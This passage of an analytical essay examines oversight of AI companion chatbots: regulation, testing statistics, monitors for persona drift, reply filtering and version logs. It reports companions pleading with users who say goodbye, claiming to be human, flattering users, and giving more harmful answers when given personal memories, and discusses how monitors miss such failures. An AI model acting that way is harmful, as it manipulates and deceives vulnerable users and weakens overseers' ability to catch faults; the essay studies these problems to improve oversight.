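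Chinese regulators have better access to evidence than a user suing in California. Providers must keep logs, and those with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must also submit a safety assessment that covers how long people use the service. Regulators can inspect premises and order a service to stop. Fines are capped at only 200,000 yuan (under $30,000), even in cases of harm to someone's life or health, unless another law sets a higher fine.

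The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines for large companies can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

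The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 list, as an example of a prohibited practice, a game that uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. The guidelines aren't binding, and a case about adults would be harder to make. An A/B test might show that a reward schedule made people stay longer, but the extra 80 seconds in the farewell study fall far short of significant harm. Italy's €5 million fine against Replika's maker in 2025 was instead based on data protection law, and concerned the legal basis for using people's data and the lack of effective age checks.

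### Changes of personality

None of these laws directly restricts the surprise that users resent most, an update that changes their companion's character. Dorota's developer could remove her brother and her bluntness overnight and still comply with the New York and California laws, as long as the new character came with the required notices and crisis protocol. A user might have a claim under general consumer law if the firm had advertised a stable personality, but the companion laws would add little to that claim.

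China's rules go a little further. Article 22 requires a safety assessment when new technology causes a major change in the service, and Article 20 requires providers to tell users, if they can, before they stop offering it. Replacing the model behind a character may not count as stopping the service. A Chinese provider that made an update like OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o might therefore have to send a report to the regulator but not have to warn users who were attached to the old model.

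## What does oversight need to predict?

A law that requires safeguards is only useful if somebody can tell whether a companion will keep to them. Overseers therefore need to predict how often and in what circumstances a companion will break its limits, which is easier than predicting what it will say. Variety in wording and jokes adds somewhat to this work. A character that changes after testing is a bigger problem, because the old test results may no longer apply.

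Overseers have four main tasks, and each depends on a different prediction.

| Task | What the overseer has to predict |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | How often the companion will break a limit in real use |
| Monitoring | What a failure will look like in the logs, and how often ordinary conversations will look the same |
| Reconstructing an incident | Whether the same model will behave the same way again, given the same text and settings |
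| Correcting a fault | Whether a change will remove the fault, for how long, and what else it will alter |

The argument that commerce conflicts with this work has three premises:

1. Oversight depends on predicting what a companion will do.
2. The market rewards companions that people can't predict.
3. Nobody can separate the unpredictability that the market rewards from the unpredictability that oversight has to exclude.

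If all three are true, companion firms profit from making their products harder to oversee.

### Does oversight depend on predicting conduct?

It does, but "conduct" can mean the companion's exact words or just whether those words stay within a limit. Robotics has separate measures for the two. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, measure a robot's predictability by how probable its movements would seem to someone who knows its goal. They measure safety by a margin such as this one:

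margin = 1 − F/F_max

F is the force the robot applies when it touches a person, and F_max is the most force the situation allows. A robot arm that takes a different path every time can still keep F below F_max. Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to be predictable as well as safe, because people nearby have to anticipate their movements. They also warn that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials.

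The best reply to the premise is therefore that overseers need to predict the limits of a companion's behavior rather than its exact sentences. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction. It reports that a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters, but that particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. Similarly, an overseer might know a companion's failure rate without knowing which conversation will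 go wrong.

The comparison also shows what could go wrong, since a seasonal average is a good guide only while the climate stays the same. One of the paper's examples is a role-play product, the fantasy game AI Dungeon. It ran on an adapted version of GPT-3, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic, so the developer had in effect released a general-purpose model instead of the storyteller it intended. In 2022 the main worry was that developers didn't know what their models could do. Companions add a worry about what a fairly well understood model will do after months with one user.

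Limits on language are also harder to measure than limits on force. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a scale from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the judge scored the advice at about 5, or "safe". When the judge's input described a highly vulnerable user, for example one facing debt, illness and isolation together, it scored the same replies at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The models gave better advice when the question included up to five facts about the user, but this did not close the gap.

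The scores depend on the judge, which the researchers did not formally validate against human ratings. But it is plausible that more vulnerable users get worse advice, in which case an average can hide the risk to them. If a tenth of users are highly vulnerable and their advice scores 3 while everyone else's scores 5.5, the average is 5.25, which looks fine. An overseer therefore has to predict who will talk to the companion as well as what it will say.

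### Does the market reward unpredictability?

The evidence for this premise is mixed. Users ask for new jokes and stories from a character they recognise, and Chai's experiments could not separate the effect of variety from that of quality. Some designers do want the character itself to change. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* describes an audit that runs a persona through a compressed lifetime. The persona fails if it ignores what has happened to it or returns to an earlier stage. A developer who adopted that standard would consider a persona defective if it never changed after release. The paper is a design proposal and doesn't show that customers will pay for a persona that changes.

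Some of the worst profitable conduct, such as pleading with users who say goodbye, is easy to predict. Users who want something that an overseer might forbid usually want it dependably. Replika's subscribers were angry that erotic role-play had stopped, and they are unlikely to have been happier with a companion that offered it at random. The premise that there is demand for unpredictability is therefore reasonable for surface variation and doubtful for character change, and there is little sign of demand for unexpected boundary failures.

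### Can anyone separate the two kinds?

Testers can fairly easily separate surface variation from boundary failure, because they can score breaches and ignore jokes. Meta's characters also mostly became more engaging after launch without getting noticeably worse at following instructions. Random sampling can still lead a model to break a limit that exists only in the prompt, but not one enforced in code. In N.E.K.O, one of the companions whose code Feng and colleagues read, the program pauses unprompted messages after the user says goodbye, and the model can't override the pause.

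Character change is harder to separate, because overseers use character to predict conduct they haven't tested. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the model behaves like a character in a story. Readers can often guess how a character will act in a new situation, and an overseer who knows that Dorota is honest similarly has some reason to expect honesty on subjects that no test covered. If her character changes, the overseer loses that reason.

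Some evidence links character change to harmful answers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found a correlation between a model's distance from the Assistant and its harmful answers, which suggests that distance accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in harmfulness. Character change is therefore a warning sign, but most of the variation has other causes, and a companion can change a good deal without breaking a rule.

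Surface variation in a companion's behavior does not conflict with reliability, but changes in its character partly do. How much that matters depends on how well test results from one version of the companion apply to another.

### What 3,000 tests can show

Suppose Dorota's developer runs 3,000 independent test conversations, representative of real use, and she never breaks a rule. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

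p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An AI companion with a perfect score in 3,000 conversations could still have a failure rate of about 0.1%, or about 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

Now suppose the developer offers ten personas, each of which may have any of 30 kinds of stored memory and be in any of five moods, for a total of 1,500 combinations. With 3,000 tests, each combination gets two. If the developer knows nothing that connects one combination to another, the upper bound for each is about 78%. Lowering it to 0.1% for every combination would take about 3,000 tests each, or 4.5 million in all. A large firm could perhaps afford that many simulated conversations, but every real user's memories are different, so they don't fall into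 30 kinds.

The developer may pool the 3,000 results if every combination shares a fixed limit that works the same way, because each test of one persona is then also a test of the others. One example is a pause that code enforces after a goodbye, provided that persona, memory and mood can't affect it.

Pooling is also valid for estimating the average failure rate, as long as the mix of tests matches the mix of real conversations. But particular users can have a much higher failure rate than the average. Suppose one combination fails half the time and the others never do. Two tests of that combination have a 25% chance of missing the problem. The overall failure rate is only 0.03%, well under the bound, but about 3,300 of 10 million conversations fail, all of them with users who have the same version of Dorota.

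Averages cause the same problem in real companion conversations. In the data that Behnam and colleagues collected, a system that looks only at the most recent messages finds the one it needs 95.9% of the time, but only 2.2% of the time when that message is far back in the history. A companion with almost no long-term memory would therefore score well on a representative test.

Pooling fails when the personality changes after testing. Tests of the version of Dorota released in March count as tests of the June version only if something connects the two, such as the same model or the same limits in code. If nothing does, the developer has run no tests of the June version, and the upper bound is 100%. Usually some of the evidence carries over, but the developer needs new tests to find out how much.

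### Forecasting failures that tests did not find

Testers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce a given bad behavior, even if the behavior didn't appear when they tried the prompt. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities, p, grows with the number of prompts. In their model, −log p shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

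For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts makes Dorota claim to be human one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern holds, a developer who has never observed a failure could predict that the exponent will be about −2.7 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, or one time in 460, and about −1.8 for the worst of 100,000, or one time in 60.

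When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to worry, but not for promising a particular failure rate. The method relies on the ten worst prompts in the test, so an unlucky sample can make the forecasts inaccurate. More importantly for companions, it assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can partly correct for a difference between test prompts and real use, but not for changes over time.

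### Testing a companion that knows its user

A companion has no memories of its users at release, and the memories it later gains can make it less safe even when they are true and harmless. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five models requests that they should refuse, with and without memories of a simulated user's ordinary life. The models gave harmful answers more often with memories, apparently because the personal details made the requests seem innocent. The relative increase ranged from 15.8% (from 23% to 27% of requests) to 243.7% (from 9% to 31%), depending on the model and the memory software.

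These were personalised assistants rather than companions, and most users would never make the requests that were tested. But the result means that testing a companion with an empty memory can make it look safer than it will be. No memory system was the worst with every model, so a developer that has tested its memory software with one model can't assume it will be equally safe with another. OpenAI also reported that user memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general.

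Short tests also miss failures that take time to develop. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play 50 patients seeking emotional support from DeepSeek-chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 in conversations of up to 20 turns. The first breach came after 9.2 turns on average when the simulated patient followed a fixed plan and after 4.6 when the patient adapted to the replies, though breaches were about equally common overall. A test of one or two turns would have missed most of these breaches. The most common breach was a promise of certainty, such as telling someone they would definitely be fine. Breaches were also significantly more common in Chinese than in English, so testers can't safely pool results across languages.

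Another AI judge identified breaches using criteria from each patient's profile. Some of these criteria would need rewriting for companions. For example, one type of breach was describing the chatbot as the user's main or only source of support, which a romantic companion might do in character. A developer has to decide whether its product may say such things before a tester can count them as breaches.

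### Can variety hide a fault?

An unusual reply is good evidence that something is wrong if the companion is usually steady, but it may mean nothing if the companion is moody. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the companion Dorota has a fault, and that the fault would make her cold on 90% of evenings. If a healthy Dorota is cold on only 1% of evenings, one cold evening raises the probability of a fault to about 48%. If a healthy Dorota is cold on 20% of evenings, one cold evening raises it to only 4%, and it takes three in a row to reach 48%. Her moodiness delays the discovery of the fault but doesn't prevent it. The delay may be longer in practice, because this calculation assumes that her mood on one evening is independent of her mood on the others, which is rarely true.

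A companion's mood cannot explain a sincere claim to be human, so variety in its behavior is much less likely to hide a clear breach of a limit. This is another reason for overseers to look for breaches rather than odd behavior.

Users can't see some faults, however steady the companion is. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe Lita, a companion they ran for about a month with nine colleagues on the workplace chat service Slack. Lita stored facts about each user, observations about the user's habits, and notes about how Lita itself was changing. When a new observation or note shared three words with an old one, the software was supposed to strengthen the old one. It identified words by splitting the text at spaces, but Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as a single long word and never found a match. It later discarded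 73.6% of its observations about users. It kept only 12 of 61 for the person who talked to Lita most, compared with 10 of 15 for the person who talked least.

The nine users did not find the fault. On average, they rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale and its memory of past conversations at 67% of the way up. The memory rating was fair, because the store of facts worked. Only one user endorsed Lita's claim that talking with people was changing it, and the users were reasonably sceptical of that claim. Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users notice when a companion remembers something but cannot notice most of what it discards. Lita's users could list what it had stored about them, but the list didn't show what was missing.

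A recent conversation can also hide a fault. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, an agent without a persona file showed no visible loss of identity in any of the 20 sessions that followed a long, in-character exchange with a human, so a monitor that read only the replies would have passed them. Something went wrong in all ten sessions that followed a single automated check-in.

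Automated monitors can also be unreliable. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) detects persona drift by matching text against short descriptions of good and bad behavior. It first scored 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the descriptions as concrete first-person sentences instead of general maxims raised the score to 0.79, with no other change. If a detector is that sensitive to phrasing, it may well make errors on a companion that varies its style.

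Surface variation probably makes oversight harder mainly by causing more false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations. In 10 million conversations with a failure rate of 0.1%, it catches 9,000 failures and raises about 100,000 false alarms. If livelier characters double the rate of false alarms, reviewers have almost twice as much to read and find the same 9,000 failures. A firm can solve this problem if it is willing to spend the money.

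### Reconstructing an incident

Random sampling makes a companion's lie slower to investigate, but not especially difficult. Suppose Dorota tells a user that she is human, and he complains. If the developer saved everything the model read before that reply, an investigator can rerun the model on the same context many times. If the model produces the lie in 4% of runs, ten runs have a 66% chance of missing it, and the investigator needs 74 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a thousand runs, the investigator can estimate the rate, then remove one memory at a time and see which removals lower it.

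Missing records are a much more serious obstacle, especially when an agent rewrites its memories while the user is away. OpenClaw, an assistant in Feng and colleagues' sample, has an optional job that does this without notifying the user. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a design for characters that develop, addresses the problem by storing snapshots of the persona's state along with its actual behavior and the version of its beliefs it held at the time. It also tests proposed changes to the persona before making them permanent.

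Keeping old records helps investigators but can conflict with users' privacy. The companion pulse keeps facts it has replaced alongside the current ones, so an investigator could see what it had stored at the time of an incident. But when users correct a fact about themselves, the old version isn't erased. Feng and colleagues propose that users should always be able to inspect and correct records about themselves, and to inspect actions that affect the outside world, but needn't read the companion's diary. That seems reasonable for users, but an investigator would need the diary too if the software feeds it back to the model, as pulse does.

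Even complete records may not show what would have happened without a fault. Ikeda and Ishikawa established the cause of Lita's fault from its logs and source code about four months after the deployment ended. They then replayed all 184 of Lita's notes about itself with a working comparison, using an AI judge to decide which notes matched. Under a strict definition of a match, one note would have merged with an earlier one, and under a looser definition 47 would have. Two people who judged a sample of pairs by the looser definition agreed with each other barely more often than chance. Lita would also have written different notes if its memory had worked, so the fault's effect on the character remained uncertain.

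### Correcting a fault

OpenAI could correct the flattering version of GPT-4o quickly because it had an earlier version to return to. According to the company's account, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous model on Monday. Its staff had a fair idea of how that model would behave because hundreds of millions of people had been using it.

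A companion that has developed separately with each user has no such common version. Restoring the old model leaves the memories that the faulty one wrote, and restoring the old memories erases part of the relationship. A reminder in the prompt is less disruptive, but the developer has to know how long it will work. In *ContextEcho*, one reminder of the persona kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 in character for at least 20 more turns of a coding session. Someone who sends Dorota 60 messages a day would reach 20 turns before the evening.

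## How can a companion vary within fixed limits?

A developer can keep a companion both lively and testable by deciding in advance which parts of its behavior may vary. In this design, called bounded variation, jokes and topics vary freely, the core of the persona changes only with notice, and certain limits stay fixed whatever happens in the conversation. This should suit users, who mostly enjoy unexpected acts from a character they recognize, and overseers, who mostly need to know how often that character will break a rule. Many components of this design already exist, but researchers have tested few of them on companions.

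### Three layers

| Layer | In Dorota's case | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Tells anyone who sincerely asks that she is an AI; accepts a goodbye | The developer, after new tests |
| Persona core | Blunt night-shift baker, fond of bad puns, in mourning for a brother | The user at any time, or the developer after giving notice |
| Surface | Which pun, which customer, which burnt tray of rolls | Chance |

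It is hard to say exactly where the core ends. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user wanted a familiar character back, with its usual wording, emojis and excited punctuation. A developer who treated emojis as surface detail could have changed that character without realising it. The simplest remedy is to let users add to the core, so that someone who loves Dorota's sign-off can lock it.

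Users need to be able to add limits too. Some of the posts describe a chatbot that kept making a parent character's relationship with the user sexual, and another that said it would continue after being told to stop. A developer can't foresee everything users will refuse, but software outside the model can record each refusal and check later replies against it.

### Maximum variety under two caps

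In mathematical terms, the developer is trying to solve a constrained problem:

maximise V(π)

subject to E[d(y, c)] ≤ δ and P(y ∈ B) ≤ ε

Here π is the rule the software uses to choose replies, and V(π) is the variety that results. The first cap limits the average distance d between a reply, y, and the persona core, c, to at most δ. The second limits the probability that a reply falls in B, the set of replies that break a limit, to at most ε.

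Each quantity needs a measure. Variety is better measured by the number of substantially different replies than by the number of bits, which mere rewording can inflate. To measure distance, the developer could have a second model score how well each reply fits Dorota's file, or could measure and limit drift in the companion model's activations. Set B has to be a list of rules specific enough for a tester to apply.

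The caps are easy to set badly. Even with ε at 0.1%, someone who gets 60 replies a day would have a 6% chance of at least one boundary failure each day and an 83% chance over 30 days. To keep that user's monthly risk at 0.1%, the developer would have to limit failures to about one reply in 1.8 million. A cap on average distance can also allow a single reply that is wildly out of character, so a cap on each reply is safer.

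The developer must also measure distance from the saved core, not from last week's replies. Suppose Dorota starts at 9 on a ten-point scale of bluntness and the software lets her change by half a point a week. She could reach 1 in 16 weeks without failing a weekly check.

A cap is a drawback for the firm only when it rules out variety that users would want. Dorota can tell a different story about the bakery every night without coming near either cap. The caps will constrain a horror role-play or a game of dares much more often, and loosening ε would give the firm more variety in those cases.

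### Filtering several replies

One practical method is to generate more replies than the companion needs:

1. The model samples four replies to the user's message.
2. A check, which may be a second model or a set of rules, rejects any that break a limit or stray too far from the core.
3. The software picks one of the remaining replies at random.
4. If none remains, it sends a reply that the developer wrote in advance.

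Let p be the share of candidates that break a limit and q the share of those that the check catches. If the check never rejects a good reply, the share of released replies that break a limit is about

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate replies (2%) break a limit. A check that catches 95% of them removes 19 and leaves one bad reply among 981, or about 0.1%. If the developer makes the sampling more random and 60 candidates (6%) break a limit, the same check removes 57 and leaves three among 943, or about 0.3%. The check cuts failures about twentyfold in both cases, but the extra randomness still roughly triples the failure rate. To get back to 0.1%, the developer would need a check that catches about 98.4% of bad replies.

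These figures assume that bad candidates are spread evenly over conversations, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that they all occur when a user sincerely asks Dorota whether she is human. This happens in 2.5% of messages, and Dorota says yes in 80% of the candidates. The overall share of bad candidates is still 2%, and the check still catches 95% of them. But in these exchanges it passes one lie for every five honest replies, and a lie reaches the user about 11% of the time. The failure rate across all messages is nearly 0.3%, almost three times the earlier figure.

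A developer can reduce this risk by treating a rejection as a warning about the situation. If the software sent the prewritten reply whenever the check rejected two or more of the four candidates, the lie would get through in under 1% of these exchanges. But a check that wrongly rejected a tenth of good replies would also trigger the prewritten reply for about 5% of ordinary messages, and Dorota would start to sound dull and scripted.

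Choosing at random in the third step makes the companion safer as well as more varied. If 2% of candidates are bad and the check catches 95% of those, there is a 0.4% chance that at least one of the four is a bad reply that the check missed. Random choice usually passes over that reply, so only 0.1% of released replies are bad. A reward model trained on engagement might score the bad reply highest every time, for example because it pleads with the user to stay, which would raise the rate to 0.4%.

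Chai already sampled four replies to improve retention, so a firm like that would mainly need to add the check. The check also adds delay, since the app can't show a reply word by word while the software is still checking it, and Chai found that even a one-second delay shortened conversations. A competing firm has good reason to filter out replies that annoy people, but much less reason to forbid "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," because that line keeps people talking.

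Namvarpour and colleagues propose a broader version of this method, which they call a companion harness. Software around the model would assemble the persona, the memories, the user's chosen role and the permissions, then check each reply against them before sending it. It could block simulated jealousy and unwanted romantic escalation, and it would let users pause or reset the relationship. Nobody has tested the whole design. The researchers suggest comparing the same companion with this harness, with a generic harness and with no harness.

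They also say that a harness makes the model replaceable, which seems doubtful for companions. One of the users they describe could have recreated a character on another service but thought it wouldn't feel like the same companion. A harness can transfer the persona file and the memories, but not the old model's manner.

### Letting users set the personality

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight personality sliders, each with five positions. The sliders were Decency, Engagement, Profoundness, Vibrancy, Serviceability, Subservience, Neuroticism and Instability. Participants talked to the chatbot about a stressful deadline, a nightmare about being chased by a giant sandwich, and a difficult team project. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could then move one after each of its six turns.

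The software wrote the slider positions into the prompt and kept the sampling temperature at 0.3. When a participant raised Instability, the model received instructions to play an unstable character, but its sampling did not become more random. This separation is useful to an overseer because a firm can sell a moody character without increasing the randomness of the sampling.

People rarely adjusted Engagement and Decency but often named them as important. They adjusted Neuroticism, Subservience and Instability the most, and considered Neuroticism and Instability the least relevant. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that designers should guarantee Engagement, Decency and Serviceability and leave the more volatile traits adjustable. This resembles a persona core with a variable layer around it, except that the user decides how much the layer varies.

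The results support some of this advice better than the rest. Serviceability was one of the two traits people adjusted most in the nightmare conversation, which was the one most like companionship, so it is an odd trait to fix in a companion. The paper is also inconsistent about how people used the sliders. It reports in the results that 63% of participants experimented actively in the deadline conversation, but says in the discussion that most settled on a configuration early and made only small changes.

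Participants trusted the chatbot more (3.85) than they had said they trusted automated agents in general before the study (3.57). The study had no comparison group using a chatbot without sliders, so we can't tell whether control over personality caused the difference. People may just have liked this chatbot. A quarter of participants noticed little effect when they moved a slider, and one found it hard to imagine what all the settings would produce together. The study covered only a single session of about an hour, so we don't know from it whether people would keep adjusting a companion they had known for six months.

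Sliders are easy to build because they only add text to the prompt, but they make testing harder. Eight sliders with five positions each allow 390,625 personalities. Fixing three of the traits still leaves 3,125, too many to test one by one, so the developer needs limits that work the same way at every setting. Competing firms have a reason to offer such controls, and ChatGPT already has selectable personalities. A user who chose a change is also less likely to feel that the company has replaced a friend.

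### One character and one relationship

Ueno (2026), in *Mikasa*, argues for the opposite approach. Ueno claims that companions lose users mainly because the characters are badly designed and the relationship is unclear, so people have to keep working out who the companion is and what it is to them. Mikasa is a single character, a stage actor in his mid-forties, whom the software presents as the user's partner from the start. The partnership is steady but involves no exclusivity or obligation. Ueno took the idea from Japanese *oshi* culture, in which fans support one performer or character over many years.

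A fixed character can still have plenty to talk about. Mikasa can talk about the rehearsals, performances and creative problems in her job, just as Dorota can talk about late deliveries and strange customers at her bakery. Ueno contrasts this with Valentine, a character in xAI's Grok, whose background scenery jumps between world landmarks without any explanation in the story.

The evidence for Mikasa is slight. Ueno gave eight students a questionnaire about AI partners in general, not Mikasa. Asked for the most important element of an AI partner, four chose natural conversation and none chose character traits. Ueno suggests that a coherent character makes conversation feel natural without people noticing the cause. This may be right, but the theory would also have fit the opposite answer, so the questionnaire can't test it. Five of the eight also thought people turn general assistants into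 partners because they can define the relationship themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a relationship that the developer has defined for them.

The other evidence is Ueno's daily use of the character over six months, mostly through prompts in general-purpose chatbots because the app is newer. Ueno spent years developing the character and is probably its most forgiving user.

Mikasa's persona also has a technical weakness, because it is text that the software sends to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Even if the text never changes, the model can still drift in a long conversation, and OpenAI can withdraw it. A firm that promises a stable character needs either its own copy of a model or a contract that guarantees access to one.

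The main commercial drawback is that one character won't please everybody. A small firm with a well-loved character might accept this, and a loyal audience could give it an advantage. A platform with millions of characters has no reason to reduce its catalogue to one, but it could keep each character consistent once a user has started a relationship with it.

### Does a stable character deepen attachment?

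Namvarpour and colleagues, however, caution designers that a stable personality, preferences and emotional expressions "can intensify attachment". They add that giving users more ownership of a companion might do the same, or make its loss feel more personal. If they are right, a developer who prevents character change may protect users from the harm it causes but expose them to the harm of stronger attachment.

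This is a design consideration that the researchers did not measure. Their posts came from people who chose to write about their chatbots on Reddit, and the study did not compare stable and unstable companions. But the mechanism is plausible, and some of the accounts show how attachment can be used against people. One user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. A firm may therefore want a stable character for the same reason that worries the researchers, and its commercial interest in stability does not guarantee that stability is good for users.

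Making the companion less stable would be a poor remedy. The same posts describe grief after updates and distress when characters forgot things or slipped into unwanted roles, so people clearly become attached to unstable companions too. Erratic affection might even strengthen their attachment.

Namvarpour and colleagues also want a companion to have a coherent personality, but one that never claims to need the user. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. A companion can remain the same blunt baker for years without ever suggesting that she suffers when the user goes out. The rule against claiming to need the user belongs among the fixed limits, where a tester can check it.

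A trial could test the objection by assigning consenting adults to a stable or a changing version of the same companion for several months. Neither version would be allowed to plead or show distress when a user said goodbye. If the stable group became more dependent, the developer would have to weigh that against the distress that changes caused in the other group.

### A budget for surprises

Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LikeBench*, provide a rule for how often surprises should happen, though they wrote it for a different purpose. LikeBench tests how well language models adapt to a user over ten sessions. The users are simulated, and another model writes a hidden agenda for each session. To keep some of the users orderly and make others erratic, the instructions for these agendas include what the researchers call a variability budget:

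- For a predictable user, at most about 20% of sessions contain a minor twist.
- For an unpredictable user, 50–70% of sessions contain a plausible surprise, with no more than one substantive surprise per session.
- In both cases, a surprise never contradicts established facts.

A developer could reverse this and apply it to the companion. If Dorota's user talks to her once a day, she could have up to six minor twists a month under the first budget and 15 to 21 surprises under the second. She might reveal that she once failed a baking exam, as long as that didn't contradict anything she had said before. The third rule serves the same purpose as the persona core.

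If the software gave each session an independent 20% chance of a twist, about a third of ten-session runs would exceed the limit of two. Shuffling ten cards, two of them marked, and drawing one per session would produce exactly two twists. The budget for unpredictable users also permits "evolving opinions", so a developer would have to decide whether Dorota's opinions are part of her core. Pleasant surprises can also act as variable rewards, and they would be less likely to encourage compulsive checking if the developer used the budget for events in the bakery rather than for affection.

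LikeBench offers no evidence that people would enjoy a companion with such a budget. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about equally well with orderly and erratic users, but those users were simulated and awarded the scores themselves, and the researchers checked the results by hand for only five of the 50 profiles. All five models became more likable over the first three sessions and less likable between the third and the sixth, so a trial of the idea that ended after a few sessions could produce misleadingly positive results.

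The cost to the maker is moderate, since someone has to write or generate the surprises and the software must keep a reliable list of established facts. Competing firms have strong reason to add surprises if users like them. They have less reason to respect the upper limit, unless they find that too many surprises drive users away.

### Notice, old versions and logs

None of these designs helps much if the firm can replace the whole companion overnight. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) examines four traits in detail, including vulnerability to the withdrawal of a product. Four kinds of control would reduce the problem.

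| Control | Cost to the firm | Would a competitor adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change to the core | Gives users time to protest or cancel | Perhaps not, if it expects few to notice |
| Access to the old version | Computing and safety fixes for two models | Yes, as a paid feature |
| Log of persona changes | Little storage, but possible evidence in a lawsuit | A private log yes, a public one less likely |
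| History that users can take elsewhere | Makes it easier to leave | A newcomer yes, a market leader probably not |

The evidence for all four is thin, and two weeks' notice did not prevent the protests over GPT-4o. A firm could give better notice by describing what had changed and letting users try the new version beside the old one. OpenAI or any other firm could test this by giving different notices to different users.

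Offering old versions is the most direct remedy, but those versions keep their old faults. If an update corrects a companion that encourages distressed people to withdraw from the world, the firm shouldn't offer the previous version to users who miss it. Separating the layers helps because the developer can tighten the limits on every version at once without changing any character's core. The developer might have to make an urgent safety fix without notice, but can still log it.

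Permanent access may also be unwise for some users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists the absence of natural endpoints as another harmful trait, so promising to keep a companion running forever would solve one problem but worsen the other. Promising access for a fixed period, such as a year after each update, would at least let people plan.

Logs require the fewest resources of the four. Each entry could record the date, the old and new text of the persona, the model version, and whether the user, the developer or the software made the change. A persona file of 300 tokens is a kilobyte or two, so a year of daily copies would take less than a megabyte. Mikasa already has a tab that shows users which version of the code is running and another where they can read, add and delete memories. With such a log, the user could find out whether Dorota's new tenderness came from an update, and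 an investigator would have much less to guess.

Users have started to build some of these controls themselves. Namvarpour and colleagues describe people who copied old conversations into new accounts, and one who used an AI coding tool to build a replacement platform because they could not bear to wait for access to return. A firm could see this as demand for a product or as a sign that customers are leaving.

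### Giving firms a reason

In their report on the Stanford workshop, Linthicum and colleagues ask companies to build safeguards and resist incentives to maximise engagement, academics to produce long-term evidence and shared benchmarks, civil society groups to campaign and educate the public, and policymakers to set standards for age checks and liability. They also call for closer partnerships between companies and universities, to combine companies' data with academics' independence. Research on bounded variation needs such a partnership, because only a company can vary a real companion's behaviour for months and count how many users stay, but its own researchers have an interest in the result.

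The Stanford report says companions should be practice for human connection, not replacements for it. This is a reason for variety unrelated to retaining users. In Namvarpour and colleagues' study, one user found that a chatbot supplied most of what they wanted and made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. A companion that sometimes disagrees, changes the subject or has a bad night at its fictional bakery job might be better practice for friendship than one that always gives the expected comfort. Nobody has tested this, and a firm would have to resist using irritating disagreements to bring people back.

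Asking companies to resist their own incentives is the weakest of the recommendations, because a firm that gives up revenue may lose customers to one that doesn't. Liability is more promising. If checking a reply costs a hundredth of a cent, checking 10 million replies costs $1,000, the minimum that California's companion law awards an injured user for a single violation. For the limits that the law covers, checking is therefore cheap compared with the damages it could prevent. No companion law sets comparable damages for changing Dorota's character without warning, so a firm will give notice only if it expects to lose more subscribers by staying silent.
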